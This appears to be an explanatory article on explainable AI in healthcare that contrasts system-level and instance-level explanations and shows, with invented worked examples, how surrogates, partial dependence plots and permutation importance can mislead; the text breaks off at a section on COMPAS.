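# Explaining a Whole Machine-Learning System versus Explaining One Decision, and How Simplified Explanations Can Mislead

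## Machine-learning models in medicine and why people ask for explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable. Many of its test cases come from medicine, because doctors act on a model's output and are responsible for what happens to the patient. An explanation can cover the model as a whole (how it behaves across all the patients it might be used on) or a single output (why this patient got this score). Both kinds usually simplify the model, which can mislead people about how it works.

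### What a trained model is

A trained model is a function that takes a list of numbers describing a case and returns an output. Each input variable, such as the patient's age or a blood value, is called a feature.

A hospital risk score is the easiest kind to picture. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from two features: age in years and the level of lactate in the blood, which tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen. A common form for such a score is logistic regression, which adds up the features with weights and then squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. With invented weights it might look like this:

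z = −5 + 0.04 × age + 0.5 × lactate

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a 70-year-old with a lactate of 4, z is −0.2 and the calculated risk is 45%. With a lactate of 1, the same patient's risk is 15%. In a real project, a training algorithm chooses the three numbers in the first line by searching for the values that best fit the records of past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. The resulting function is the trained model.

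An image classifier is the same kind of function with far more inputs. A greyscale chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 50,176 brightness values, from which the classifier might calculate a probability of pneumonia. Such models can be very good at ranking images. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) cites one that reached an area under the curve of 0.93 on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

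### Why an open model can still be a black box

Anyone with a calculator can follow the sepsis formula and see that one extra unit of lactate always adds 0.5 to z. The X-ray classifier is much harder to follow because it is usually a neural network, which passes the pixel values through many layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step after each. If the first layer of a plain network has 1,000 such sums, each over every pixel, that layer alone takes about 50 million multiplications. A person doing one per second without stopping would need about 19 months to produce the layer's 1,000 intermediate numbers, none of which has a medical name.

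A developer can publish a neural network's code and every weight, so that anyone can repeat the calculation, and still nobody may know whether the network responds to fluid in the lung or to something else in the picture. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar write in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* that being able to write out a neural network's computation explicitly does not make it interpretable. They consider a model interpretable to the degree that a person can understand the cause of its predictions.

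A model can also be a black box because it is secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to proprietary ones. Publishing a proprietary ten-line risk score would let people see how it works, but publishing a large neural network would help much less, because the network would still be hard to understand.

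Some medical image classifiers have relied on things in the picture other than signs of disease. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) describes a pneumonia classifier that used metal tokens in the X-rays. The tokens differed between hospitals, so they indicated where an image came from and therefore how common pneumonia was there. The model's overall accuracy was high, but it generalized poorly to outside images. The paper also describes a melanoma classifier that relied on the rulers doctors place beside lesions to measure them. Such patterns are called shortcuts because they predict the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Testing on more images from the same hospitals will not expose a shortcut, because it still works there. This is one of the better reasons for wanting to know what a model relies on as well as how often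 it is right.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

One response is to build a model whose computation people can read, usually called a model interpretable by design. The sepsis formula and a short decision tree are examples. Such models can also be larger. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) cites additive models that Caruana and colleagues fitted to medical data on hundreds of thousands of patients, and that were about as accurate as the best unreadable methods.

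The other response is to keep the black box and apply a separate method after training to produce a post hoc explanation. For example, a pathologist might see a heat map over a slide of prostate tissue, next to the cancer grade that a network has assigned. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, treat such a map as something to evaluate in its own right and do not assume that it reveals the model's internal reasoning. They are cautious because the map comes from a different procedure than the grade.

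A surrogate model is a post hoc explanation that takes the form of another model. The analyst runs the black box on many patients, records its outputs, and trains a small, readable model to predict those outputs rather than the true diagnoses. People then read the small model in place of the large one. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate made of rules that mimics a black-box model for diagnosing human papillomavirus, the infection behind most cervical cancers.

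Authors often use "interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" interchangeably. Fotopoulos and colleagues found studies that called a deep network transparent based only on a heat map.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Three measures of an explanation's quality are easy to run together, and much of the trouble with simplified explanations comes from doing so.

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it explains. If the papillomavirus rules gave the same diagnosis as the black box for 90 women out of 100, their fidelity would be 90%. Rudin objects that an explanation with 90% fidelity is still wrong 10% of the time, and that a user who cannot tell which cases it gets wrong has reason to doubt it in every case.

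Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. Pathologists can test it by covering the tumour region that a heat map highlights and running the model again. If the prediction changes substantially, the region influenced the model. If the prediction barely changes, the heat map probably highlighted the wrong region, even if it looked sensible.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study with clinicians, a senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would oblige them to rethink their own view. That is reasonable with a colleague, but it carries a risk with a model, because a doctor at the bedside can judge whether a reason makes medical sense but cannot check whether the model used it.

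In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished between plausibility and faithfulness in explanations of language software, and thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. Researchers still use their definitions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies them to current language models and also adopts their view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

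A small invented case shows how far fidelity and faithfulness can drift apart. A hospital's black box flags patients for a visit from the fall-prevention team. Inside it, only one thing counts: whether the patient is 75 or older. An analyst who cannot see inside fits a one-rule surrogate and gets "flag patients who take five or more medicines". The hospital has 1,000 patients:

| | Five or more medicines | Fewer than five |
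|---|---|---|
| 75 or older | 380 | 20 |
| Under 75 | 30 | 570 |

The surrogate agrees with the black box on 380 + 570 = 950 patients, a fidelity of 95%. It is also plausible, since doctors know that heavy medication can cause falls, but it is a false account of the black box. A doctor who believed it might cut an 80-year-old's medicines from six to three and expect the flag to go away, but the flag would stay. Worse, the doctor would assume that the black box flags the 30 younger patients on many medicines, when it flags none of them.

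Higher fidelity would not fix this. If every older patient took five or more medicines and no younger one did, the two rules would agree on all 1,000 patients and the surrogate would still mention the wrong feature. *How do I fool you?* (2019) contains a theorem showing that some explanations of black boxes have perfect fidelity but are still potentially misleading. This happens when the features that an explanation leaves out can be reconstructed from those it keeps. A model could then rely on something its users would object to, while its surrogate matched its output in every case using only features they accept. Rudin argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would be the original model. That seems right if fidelity means carrying out the same computation, but not if it means matching outputs on the patients at hand, which is what people normally measure.

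A surrogate can also include a feature that the model may never have used. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data and that COMPAS seems not to be linear, so race could show up in a linear surrogate even if COMPAS does not use it. The surrogate therefore could not settle whether COMPAS depends on race, and the question remains open because the program's formula is secret.

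### Who wants an explanation, and for what

People come to a model with different jobs to do. Developers want to find faults before release, and shortcuts above all. Regulators want to check which variables a model relies on and whether it reproduces a bias in the data, and some bodies want a formula: Imrie and colleagues note that the American Joint Committee on Cancer accepts only explicit risk equations. A clinician has to decide whether to act on the output for the patient in the room, and may ask what drove the score or which earlier patients resembled this one. The patient may want to know what could be changed to get a better prediction. (Whether anyone should be obliged to provide all this is a separate dispute.)

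Even within one specialty, people need different explanations. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, an endoscopist may need to see where the lesion is, a pathologist may want evidence traceable to the tissue, and a patient needs to hear in plain language what the result means and how certain it is. But *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a systematic review, found that every study it covered aimed its explanations at AI researchers and developers.

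People wanted explanations from medical programs before those programs used opaque machine-learning models. In the 1970s, a team at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It used rules that the team wrote by hand with medical experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example: if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that it is *Neisseria*. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see, in English, the rule the program was trying to apply. Typing HOW showed the rules behind an earlier conclusion, or the words "You said so" if the doctor had supplied the fact. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the feature began as a debugging aid. A later survey of 200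 physicians found that good explanations were the top requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

MYCIN's explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because they showed the same rules the program had run. But the program had no record of why a rule was medically true, so it could not justify the rule to a student. Despite its good explanations, MYCIN did not enter routine clinical use. Holzinger and colleagues suggest this may have been because it was a stand-alone system and its rules took so much work to maintain. A neural network trained on X-rays has no such rules to show, so anyone who wants reasons for its output has to construct them afterwards.

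### Which methods researchers use

Most researchers in cancer imaging construct explanations after building the model. Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed 371 studies that applied explanation methods to cancer scans and found that 305 (82.2%) used only post hoc explanation. Another 45 (12.1%) combined it with a model interpretable by design, and 21 (5.7%) used only an interpretable model. Among the 305 post hoc studies, 163 produced heat maps or other visual displays, 111 scored the relevance of features, and five used surrogates or similar simplifications as their main approach.

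Three explanation methods recur across healthcare. SHAP and LIME score input features, and Grad-CAM produces heat maps. In the 36 empirical studies that Aravindkumar and colleagues reviewed, SHAP appeared in 21, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11, with some studies using more than one. Shiddik (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, reports a similar lead for SHAP, at 54% of 70 studies. That figure deserves less weight because the 70 include reviews and opinion pieces, which the stated criteria should have excluded, and the counts of relevant articles by database add up to 77, not 70.

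All these reviews covered only work that aimed to explain something, so they do not show how common explanation is in medical machine learning generally. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 40 of 213 studies used any explanation method. The most common methods also vary by field. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, 61 of 121 studies used some method, and 45 of those ranked features by importance while nine used SHAP. Wide use does not show that a method works best. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular professionals, attributes the repeated choice of SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM to popularity rather than to any systematic comparison.

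## Explaining a whole system versus explaining one decision

Researchers usually call an explanation of a whole model "global" and an explanation of a single output "local." Plainer names are "system-level" and "instance-level."

### Two kinds of claim about a function

Let f be the model, x the feature values of one patient, and f(x) the model's output. A system-level explanation is a claim about f over a population of inputs. For example, "for every patient in this hospital, a higher lactate gives a higher score" is true of the sepsis formula. An instance-level explanation is a claim about why f gave f(x) for one particular x. For the 70-year-old with a lactate of 4, it might be "the score is 45%, and with a lactate of 1 it would have been 15%".

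That explanation mentions a second, imaginary input. Most instance-level explanations do the same, at least implicitly, because the number f(x) explains nothing without something to compare it with. The claim is still about one patient, since it implies nothing about the others.

A very small model makes both levels easy to see. Suppose a model predicts the risk of a bad outcome from two yes-or-no features: whether the patient is frail (F) and whether the patient is on a certain drug (D). Half the patients are frail, half are on the drug, and the two features are independent, so each combination describes a quarter of the population. This four-patient model, invented for illustration, gives one risk for each kind of patient:

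| | Not on the drug | On the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Not frail | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Frail | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Two sentences can explain the whole system completely. Patients who are not on the drug have a predicted risk of 40%, whether or not they are frail. The drug lowers the predicted risk by 20 percentage points in patients who are not frail and raises it by 20 points in patients who are. The effect of one feature depends on the value of the other, which statisticians call an interaction.

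For a frail patient on the drug, the instance-level explanation is that the model predicted 60% because the patient is both frail and on the drug. Off the drug the prediction would have been 40%, and without the frailty it would have been 20%. For a patient on the drug who is not frail, the explanation is that the model predicted 20%, and would have predicted 40% off the drug. Both are true. But a doctor who had read only the one about the patient who is not frail might expect the drug to lower the next patient's score too, and would be wrong if that patient were frail. (All these statements describe the model's predictions. They do not establish what the drug does to anyone.)

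Whether a claim about a whole system is true depends on the population it covers. "The drug raises the predicted risk" is true for every patient on a ward where all are frail and false for every patient in a sports clinic where none are, although f is the same function in both places. Papers define the population differently. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) asks for a simple model that matches the black box on "a suitable region" of the possible inputs. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) requires a global explanation to hold for every possible input, which would include combinations of features that no patient has. This second standard is much harder to meet, but a claim that meets it also holds for unusual patients.

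### Scope and depth

The number of cases an explanation covers is its scope. Its depth is a separate matter: an explanation can describe only which inputs go with which outputs, or it can also describe the steps inside the model. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, keep the two choices apart. In their framework, a designer decides whether to explain internal processes or input-output behaviour, and also whether to explain the entire model or a single prediction. That gives four combinations, each of which answers a different question:

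| | Input-output behaviour | Internal mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | Which findings raise the score across patients? | What does each part of the model compute? |
| One case | Which of this patient's findings raised the score? | Which internal steps led to this output? |

Barda and colleagues explained a model's predictions one case at a time. The model estimated whether a child in intensive care would die in hospital, using data from up to 24 hours before the death. It was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, in this case 100 trees using 146 features, and its area under the curve was 0.94. The proposed displays showed nurses and doctors how much each finding had influenced the prediction for one child. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features and can be calculated from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

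The same forest could also be explained in the ways listed in the table's other cells. A ranking of the 146 features by their influence across all the children would describe its behaviour in all cases. To follow the mechanism for one child, a doctor would have to read 100 paths, one through each tree, and then see how the forest combined the results. The Shapley display shows neither the ranking nor the paths. A nurse who wants to know which findings to check may not need them, but a developer looking for a coding error would need the paths.

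Explaining the internal mechanism for all cases is hardest with neural networks, whose intermediate numbers have no medical names. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) tried to supply such names for MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and their written reports. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's internal numbers so that only a few units are active for any one image, and used a medical language model to propose a name for each unit. On images from CheXpert, the new units matched single concepts better than MedCLIP's original numbers did. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) likewise found units that corresponded to anatomy in image models trained without labels. A dictionary of such units applies to every image, but it explains only part of the mechanism because it does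 not show how a classifier combines the units into a diagnosis.

The AI company Anthropic developed attribution graphs to explain the mechanism behind a single output. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes the company's description of them as a way to "trace the chain of intermediate steps" from a specific prompt to the response. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies the method to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model identifies candidate diagnoses from reported symptoms. Decades earlier, MYCIN's HOW command gave doctors an explanation that belongs in the same cell of the table.

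### How other authors draw the line

Several authors have proposed their own pairs of terms, most of which mix scope with depth somewhere. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, distinguish between two levels of explainability. The first covers how a system reaches conclusions in general, and the second covers which features were important for an individual prediction. They compare this with laboratory testing, where doctors know the chemical reactions behind a test but cannot explain any individual result. On this view, medical AI could offer explanations of individual results that ordinary tests do not.

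The comparison helps explain scope, but it pairs explanations of different depth. The chemical reactions are the mechanism of a laboratory test, while the ranking of important features that Amann and colleagues offer as the AI counterpart describes a model's behaviour. A doctor who learns that lactate ranks first in a sepsis model still knows far less about that model than a chemist knows about the lactate test.

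In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, a paper on European data-protection law, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguish explanations of "system functionality" from explanations of "specific decisions". They point out that an organisation can explain only system functionality before a decision, but can explain both afterwards. Their "system functionality" covers not only f but also the system's purpose and likely consequences, such as lenders using a credit score to set an interest rate, which nobody could learn from even a readable scoring formula.

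In computer science, the standard terms come from *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018). Its "model explanation" problem is to find a readable model that mimics the whole black box. Its "outcome explanation" problem is to give the reasons for one output without having to explain the rest. These two problems correspond to the system level and the instance level, but the survey defines a model explanation as a kind of surrogate and measures its success by fidelity. The fall-prevention surrogate would score well by that measure, even though it named the wrong feature.

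Guidotti and colleagues also list "inspection", which means producing a picture or text that helps people understand how a black box works or why it tends to make certain predictions. One of their examples is the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's output changes on average as one feature varies. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, class the same plot as a global explanation. Their classification seems better, because the plot describes the model's behaviour across a population. Inspection differs from model explanation in producing a graph rather than a substitute model, which is a difference in the form of the answer, so it does not need a level of its own.

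Philosophers have made the distinction in a third way. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and input data. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) applies this framework to medicine and equates the distinction between functional and run opacity with the one between global and local.

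Creel's categories match the global and local labels in scope, but they include more. Functional transparency requires knowing the rules by which the model turns inputs into outputs, whereas many global explanations describe only its behaviour. Run transparency also covers faults that no statement about f could reveal. In Creel's example of a telescope carried by a balloon, cosmic rays can flip bits in the hardware and corrupt the data.

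Hospitals have more ordinary versions of the problem. Suppose a laboratory sends lactate in milligrams per decilitre to software that expects millimoles per litre. A value that should be 2 arrives as 18, and the sepsis formula gives a 70-year-old a risk of 99.9% instead of 23%. An instance-level explanation would correctly attribute the high score to a lactate of 18. An alert doctor might find that number suspicious, but only someone who knew how the data reached the program could tell that the units were wrong.

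### Groups of patients and the system in use

An explanation can also cover a group of patients. *Interpretable machine learning for dementia* (Martin, Townend and colleagues, 2023), a review of 92 studies, lists group-level explanations alongside those for the model and the individual. An analyst can produce one by averaging individual explanations, for example those for everyone diagnosed with dementia. In terms of f, a group-level explanation is a system-level explanation for a smaller population, so it needs no separate definition.

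The choice of group can greatly change the explanation. In the four-patient model, splitting patients by frailty shows that the drug raises the predicted risk by 20 points for every frail patient and lowers it by 20 points for every other patient. Splitting them by eye colour would put both kinds of patient in each group, where the drug's two effects cancel on average. An analyst who does not already suspect that frailty matters may well split by something else.

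The level a method belongs to is not always obvious. Occlusion covers part of an image and runs the model again. It compares f at one patient's scan with f at altered copies of that scan, so it fits the definition of an instance-level explanation, whether or not the resulting map is good. Martin and colleagues consider occlusion unsuitable for patient-specific explanations because it relies on what the model learned from all its training examples, but every explanation of a trained model relies on that.

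"System" can also mean the model together with the alert threshold, the display, the people who read it and the workflow around them. Suppose a hospital uses the four-patient model to send alerts to a pharmacist. With a threshold of 50%, only frail patients on the drug trigger an alert. With a threshold of 30%, all patients do except those who are on the drug and not frail. If a doctor asks why a frail patient off the drug produced no alert, the answer is that the model f predicted 40% and the hospital had set the threshold, which is not part of f, at 50%.

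Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, urge researchers to evaluate how people and machines perform together, not only how each performs alone. Hatherley and colleagues want explanations of the model to come with "institutional explanations", an idea they take from Theunissen and Browning. These cover, for example, the developer's design decisions, its efforts to avoid bias and its work with the people who will use the system. Even a complete system-level explanation of f contains none of this, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the model would probably want both.

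### Three models that test the distinction

In a linear score, the same formula can explain both the whole system and a single decision. The sepsis formula adds 0.5 to z for each unit of lactate in every patient, so this weight describes the whole system. The weight also gives lactate's contribution for one patient, so a lactate of 4 adds 4 × 0.5 = 2. Wachter and colleagues accept simple and linear models as an exception to their rule about timing, because anyone with the full formula can in principle work out the reasons for a decision before it happens.

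Even here, the explanation of the whole system differs slightly from the explanation of one decision once the output is a probability. For a 70-year-old, raising the lactate from 1 to 2 increases the calculated risk by about 8 percentage points, and raising it from 4 to 5 increases it by about 12. Each unit of lactate adds the same amount to z for every patient, but its effect on the risk depends on the patient's starting risk.

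The gap between explaining one decision and explaining the whole system is much wider for a large decision tree. A tree that applies 20 yes-or-no tests in a row can have more than a million end points, yet a doctor can follow one patient's path by reading 20 tests. Martin and colleagues count decision trees as interpretable because users can trace an output back to the inputs, a criterion that applies to single cases. Guidotti and colleagues note that even reading paths one by one becomes much more complex when the tree is very deep. Creel objects more generally that transparent individual paths do not make the whole system transparent. Otherwise, a program might count as transparent merely because people could trace the one path that produces an error message.

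A path can also be a poor explanation of the case it belongs to. Suppose the hospital turns the four-patient model, with its 50% threshold, into a tree that tests frailty first and the drug second. The path for a frail patient off the drug is "frail, not on the drug, no alert". This accurately records the computation, but frailty didn't affect the result, because no patient off the drug triggers an alert.

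Bassan and colleagues have an exact term for what the path misses. A set of features S is a sufficient reason for the output at x if fixing those features at the patient's values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take:

f(x on S, z on the rest) = f(x), for every possible z

For the frail patient off the drug, the drug feature alone is sufficient. For a patient who is neither frail nor on the drug, either feature alone is sufficient, so there are two equally short explanations and no reason to prefer either. A global sufficient reason must satisfy the same equation for every x as well as every z, so in this model it must contain both features.

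Bassan and colleagues proved that every model has exactly one global sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed, but the number of such reasons for a single case can grow exponentially with the number of features. For example, if an alert fires when at least 10 of 20 warning signs are present and a patient has all 20, any 10 of them are sufficient, so the alert has 184,756 minimal explanations. Two doctors could therefore receive correct explanations of the same alert that have no warning sign in common.

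The number of candidates affects how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason. For decision trees, a computer can quickly find the smallest global reason, but finding the smallest reason for one case is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast in the worst case. For linear models, one case is easier because the algorithm can calculate each feature's contribution from its weight and value. For all cases, it has to rule out every combination in which a feature with a small weight tips a close decision. For neural networks, both tasks are hard, and explaining one case is harder. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) adds that if the population is a fixed set of recorded cases, a minimal global explanation is quick to compute even for neural networks, while a local one remains hard.

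These results count against the common assumption that explaining one decision must be easier than explaining the whole system, but they do not show that the global explanation is more useful. For the alert with 20 warning signs, the global explanation is a list of all 20. For the four-patient model, it is "frailty and the drug", which leaves out that the drug works in opposite directions.

A nearest-neighbour model has no compact general rule. It stores the records of past patients, finds the few most similar to the new one (five, say) and takes the share who had the outcome as the predicted risk. The instance-level explanation can be very natural, such as "three of the five most similar patients developed sepsis, so the risk is 60%". A doctor can look up those five patients and judge whether they are comparable. With hundreds of features the explanation is less convincing, because those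 five were selected by a long sum of small differences.

At the system level, we can describe this model's mechanism in one sentence, but nobody could tell from that sentence which patients get high scores. The scores depend on the stored records, so a complete account of the model's behaviour would have to include all of them. A shorter account would have to summarise the records, and would be wrong for some patients.

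## Summaries of a whole model and what they leave out

A forest of 100 trees is too large for anyone to read in full, so analysts who want to know how such a model behaves across a population have to summarize it. They can average its outputs, test how much its accuracy depends on each feature, or fit a simpler model to it. Each of these summaries discards something, and the four-patient model is small enough to show exactly what is lost.

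### Averages and individual curves

To draw a partial dependence plot for the drug, the analyst takes every patient's record, sets the drug to "no" regardless of what the patient really takes, runs the model on the altered records and averages the results. The analyst then does the same with "yes". For a feature with many values, such as age, the procedure runs once for each value v:

PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(v, rᵢ)

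N is the number of patients, and rᵢ stands for patient i's real values on all the other features. In the four-patient model the calculation looks like this:

| | Drug set to "no" | Drug set to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Not frail | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Frail | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The plot is a flat line, so someone who saw only the plot would conclude that the drug makes no difference, although starting or stopping it changes every patient's prediction by 20 percentage points. The plot for frailty rises from 0.30 to 0.50, but that 20-point increase doesn't match any patient either, because frailty adds 40 points for patients on the drug and nothing for the rest.

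In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each patient, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The curve for patient i plots f(v, rᵢ) as v varies. The first two rows of the table are the ICE curves for the drug, and the partial dependence plot is their average. Plotted together, the ICE curves show that the prediction falls for half the patients and rises for the other half.

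To show that this also happens with a trained model, Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial cases in which one feature pushed the outcome up or down depending on the sign of another. They then fitted boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees. In the partial dependence plot, the feature seemed hardly to matter, while the ICE curves clearly rose or fell. They found a milder version in data on house prices in Boston. A random forest's average prediction barely changed with the age of the homes in a district. But colouring the curves by the number of rooms showed that the predicted price tended to rise with age where homes were large and to fall where they were small.

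Colouring the curves by a second feature worked because that feature mattered. An analyst with 46 features has 45 others to choose from for each plot, and a real model may combine three or four features at once. ICE curves can therefore show that an average obscures differences between patients without showing which patients differ or why.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts after the analyst shuffles one feature's values among the patients. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, write it as the average loss after shuffling minus the average loss before:

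importance of feature j = (1/N) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − (1/N) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here yᵢ is patient i's actual outcome (0 or 1), and L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between yᵢ and the predicted risk.

Suppose the four-patient model's risks are accurate, so that 20% of the patients with a prediction of 0.20 have the bad outcome, and so on. Its average squared error is still 0.22, because even a perfectly accurate risk of 40% doesn't determine which patients will be affected. Shuffling the drug column gives half the patients the wrong value, which moves their predictions by 0.20 and adds 0.20² = 0.04 to their expected squared error. The average increase across all patients is 0.02, which is the drug's importance. Shuffling frailty changes nothing for patients off the drug, but it moves half the predictions for patients on it by 0.40. These patients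 are a quarter of the total, so frailty's importance is ¼ × 0.40² = 0.04.

Permutation importance therefore detects the drug that partial dependence missed, but it doesn't show whether the drug raises or lowers risk. A model that added 20 points to the risk of everyone on the drug would give the drug the same importance of 0.02. Rankings based on the average size of SHAP values also omit the direction of the effect.

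The two summaries are more useful together. If a feature has a flat partial dependence plot but an importance clearly above zero, its effects must differ between patients and cancel out on average. An analyst who sees this should check the ICE curves before reporting that the feature doesn't matter.

### Global surrogates

To fit a global surrogate g to a black box f, the analyst usually chooses a simple form for g and then finds the version that minimises the average of (f(x) − g(x))² across the whole population.

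The simplest choice for the four-patient model is an additive form, a + b × F + c × D, where F and D are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The best fit is

g = 0.30 + 0.20 × F

The drug has disappeared. Its coefficient c is zero because its average effect is zero. A common measure of fidelity is R², the share of the variation in f that g reproduces. Adding up over the four kinds of patient:

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − average f)² = 1 − 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.5

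An R² of 0.5 shows that the surrogate is missing something, but not what. Looking for the patients it fits worst would not help, because it is off by 10 points for every patient. If the analyst instead changes the surrogate's form by adding a term for the product of frailty and the drug, the best fit becomes 0.40 − 0.20 × D + 0.40 × F × D, which reproduces the model exactly.

In *Explainable AI in Healthcare: to Explain, to Predict, or to Describe?*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) object that post hoc explanations can leave out strong interactions and non-linear effects because people find them hard to take in, even though those patterns are what justified using a complex model. If an additive surrogate fits the model almost perfectly, the hospital may not need the black box.

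Decision trees and lists of rules can express interactions, but they have other drawbacks. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) points out that rules have to cut a smooth effect into arbitrary bands. A rule such as "lactate above 2 means higher risk" would show a sudden jump in risk that the sepsis formula doesn't contain. A tree that follows a complex model closely may also be far too large to read.

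Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, tried to avoid this problem by computing only the path that one patient would follow through the tree, so the amount of computation grows with the tree's depth and not its total size. Because every path belongs to the same tree, the explanations for different patients are consistent. The algorithm can also produce the tree's first few layers as a partial summary of the model. Its guarantees apply when features are yes-or-no and all combinations are equally likely, which is true of the four-patient model but not of real patients.

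### Patients who could not exist

Partial dependence plots, ICE curves and permutation importance all run the model on altered records. When features are correlated, some of those records describe impossible people. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children, and people who finished high school before they were born. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's outputs for them are unchecked, but those outputs count towards the average as much as any others.

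Suppose that doctors never give the drug to frail patients and that the other three kinds of patient are equally common. Everyone who actually takes the drug has a predicted risk of 0.20. But to calculate the partial dependence for "yes", the analyst also puts the frail third of patients on the drug, and the average becomes ⅔ × 0.20 + ⅓ × 0.60 = 0.33. No patient's record supports the 0.60. If the training algorithm had happened to produce 0.90 instead, the average would be 0.43 and the plot would suggest that the drug raises the predicted risk, even though it lowers the prediction for every patient who might receive it.

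The amount of harm this does depends on the model. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that in linear models fitted by least squares, a feature's expected importance depends only on its weight and on how much it varies, so impossible records do not distort it. They can distort it in forests and neural networks, because the behaviour of these models in one region of the data implies little about their behaviour in another.

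Borgonovo and colleagues propose three ways to keep the altered records realistic. In one, the analyst predicts the feature from all the others and shuffles only the prediction errors, so a patient with a high expected lactate keeps a fairly high one. The analyst works on a transformed scale that keeps every new value within the range of the real ones. Another method uses artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations, and the third takes small steps away from each patient's real value. In tests where the researchers knew which features mattered, these methods identified them much better than ordinary shuffling did. The researchers also prove that shuffling prediction errors gives records with the same distribution as the real ones if the features depend on each other in a particular smooth way (a Gaussian copula). A strict rule such as "never give this drug to frail patients"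 breaks that condition.

Restricting the shuffle also changes what the importance score measures. The invented fall-prevention model uses only age, flagging everyone 75 or older, but older patients in that hospital usually take five or more medicines. Shuffling the age groups among all 1,000 patients would change about 480 flags, while shuffling them only among patients in the same medicine group would change about 94. If the two features matched perfectly, the restricted shuffle would change no flags, and age would get an importance of zero even though the model uses nothing else. So ordinary shuffling is the better test of whether a model uses a feature, while restricted shuffling measures what the feature adds to the others.

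Shuffling the medicines would change no flags with either method. Permutation importance would therefore have shown that the surrogate was wrong to explain the fall-prevention flags by medicines, despite its 95% fidelity.

### COMPAS and the wrong variables

In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) also use ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS to argue that surrogate models often depend on different variables from the original model.

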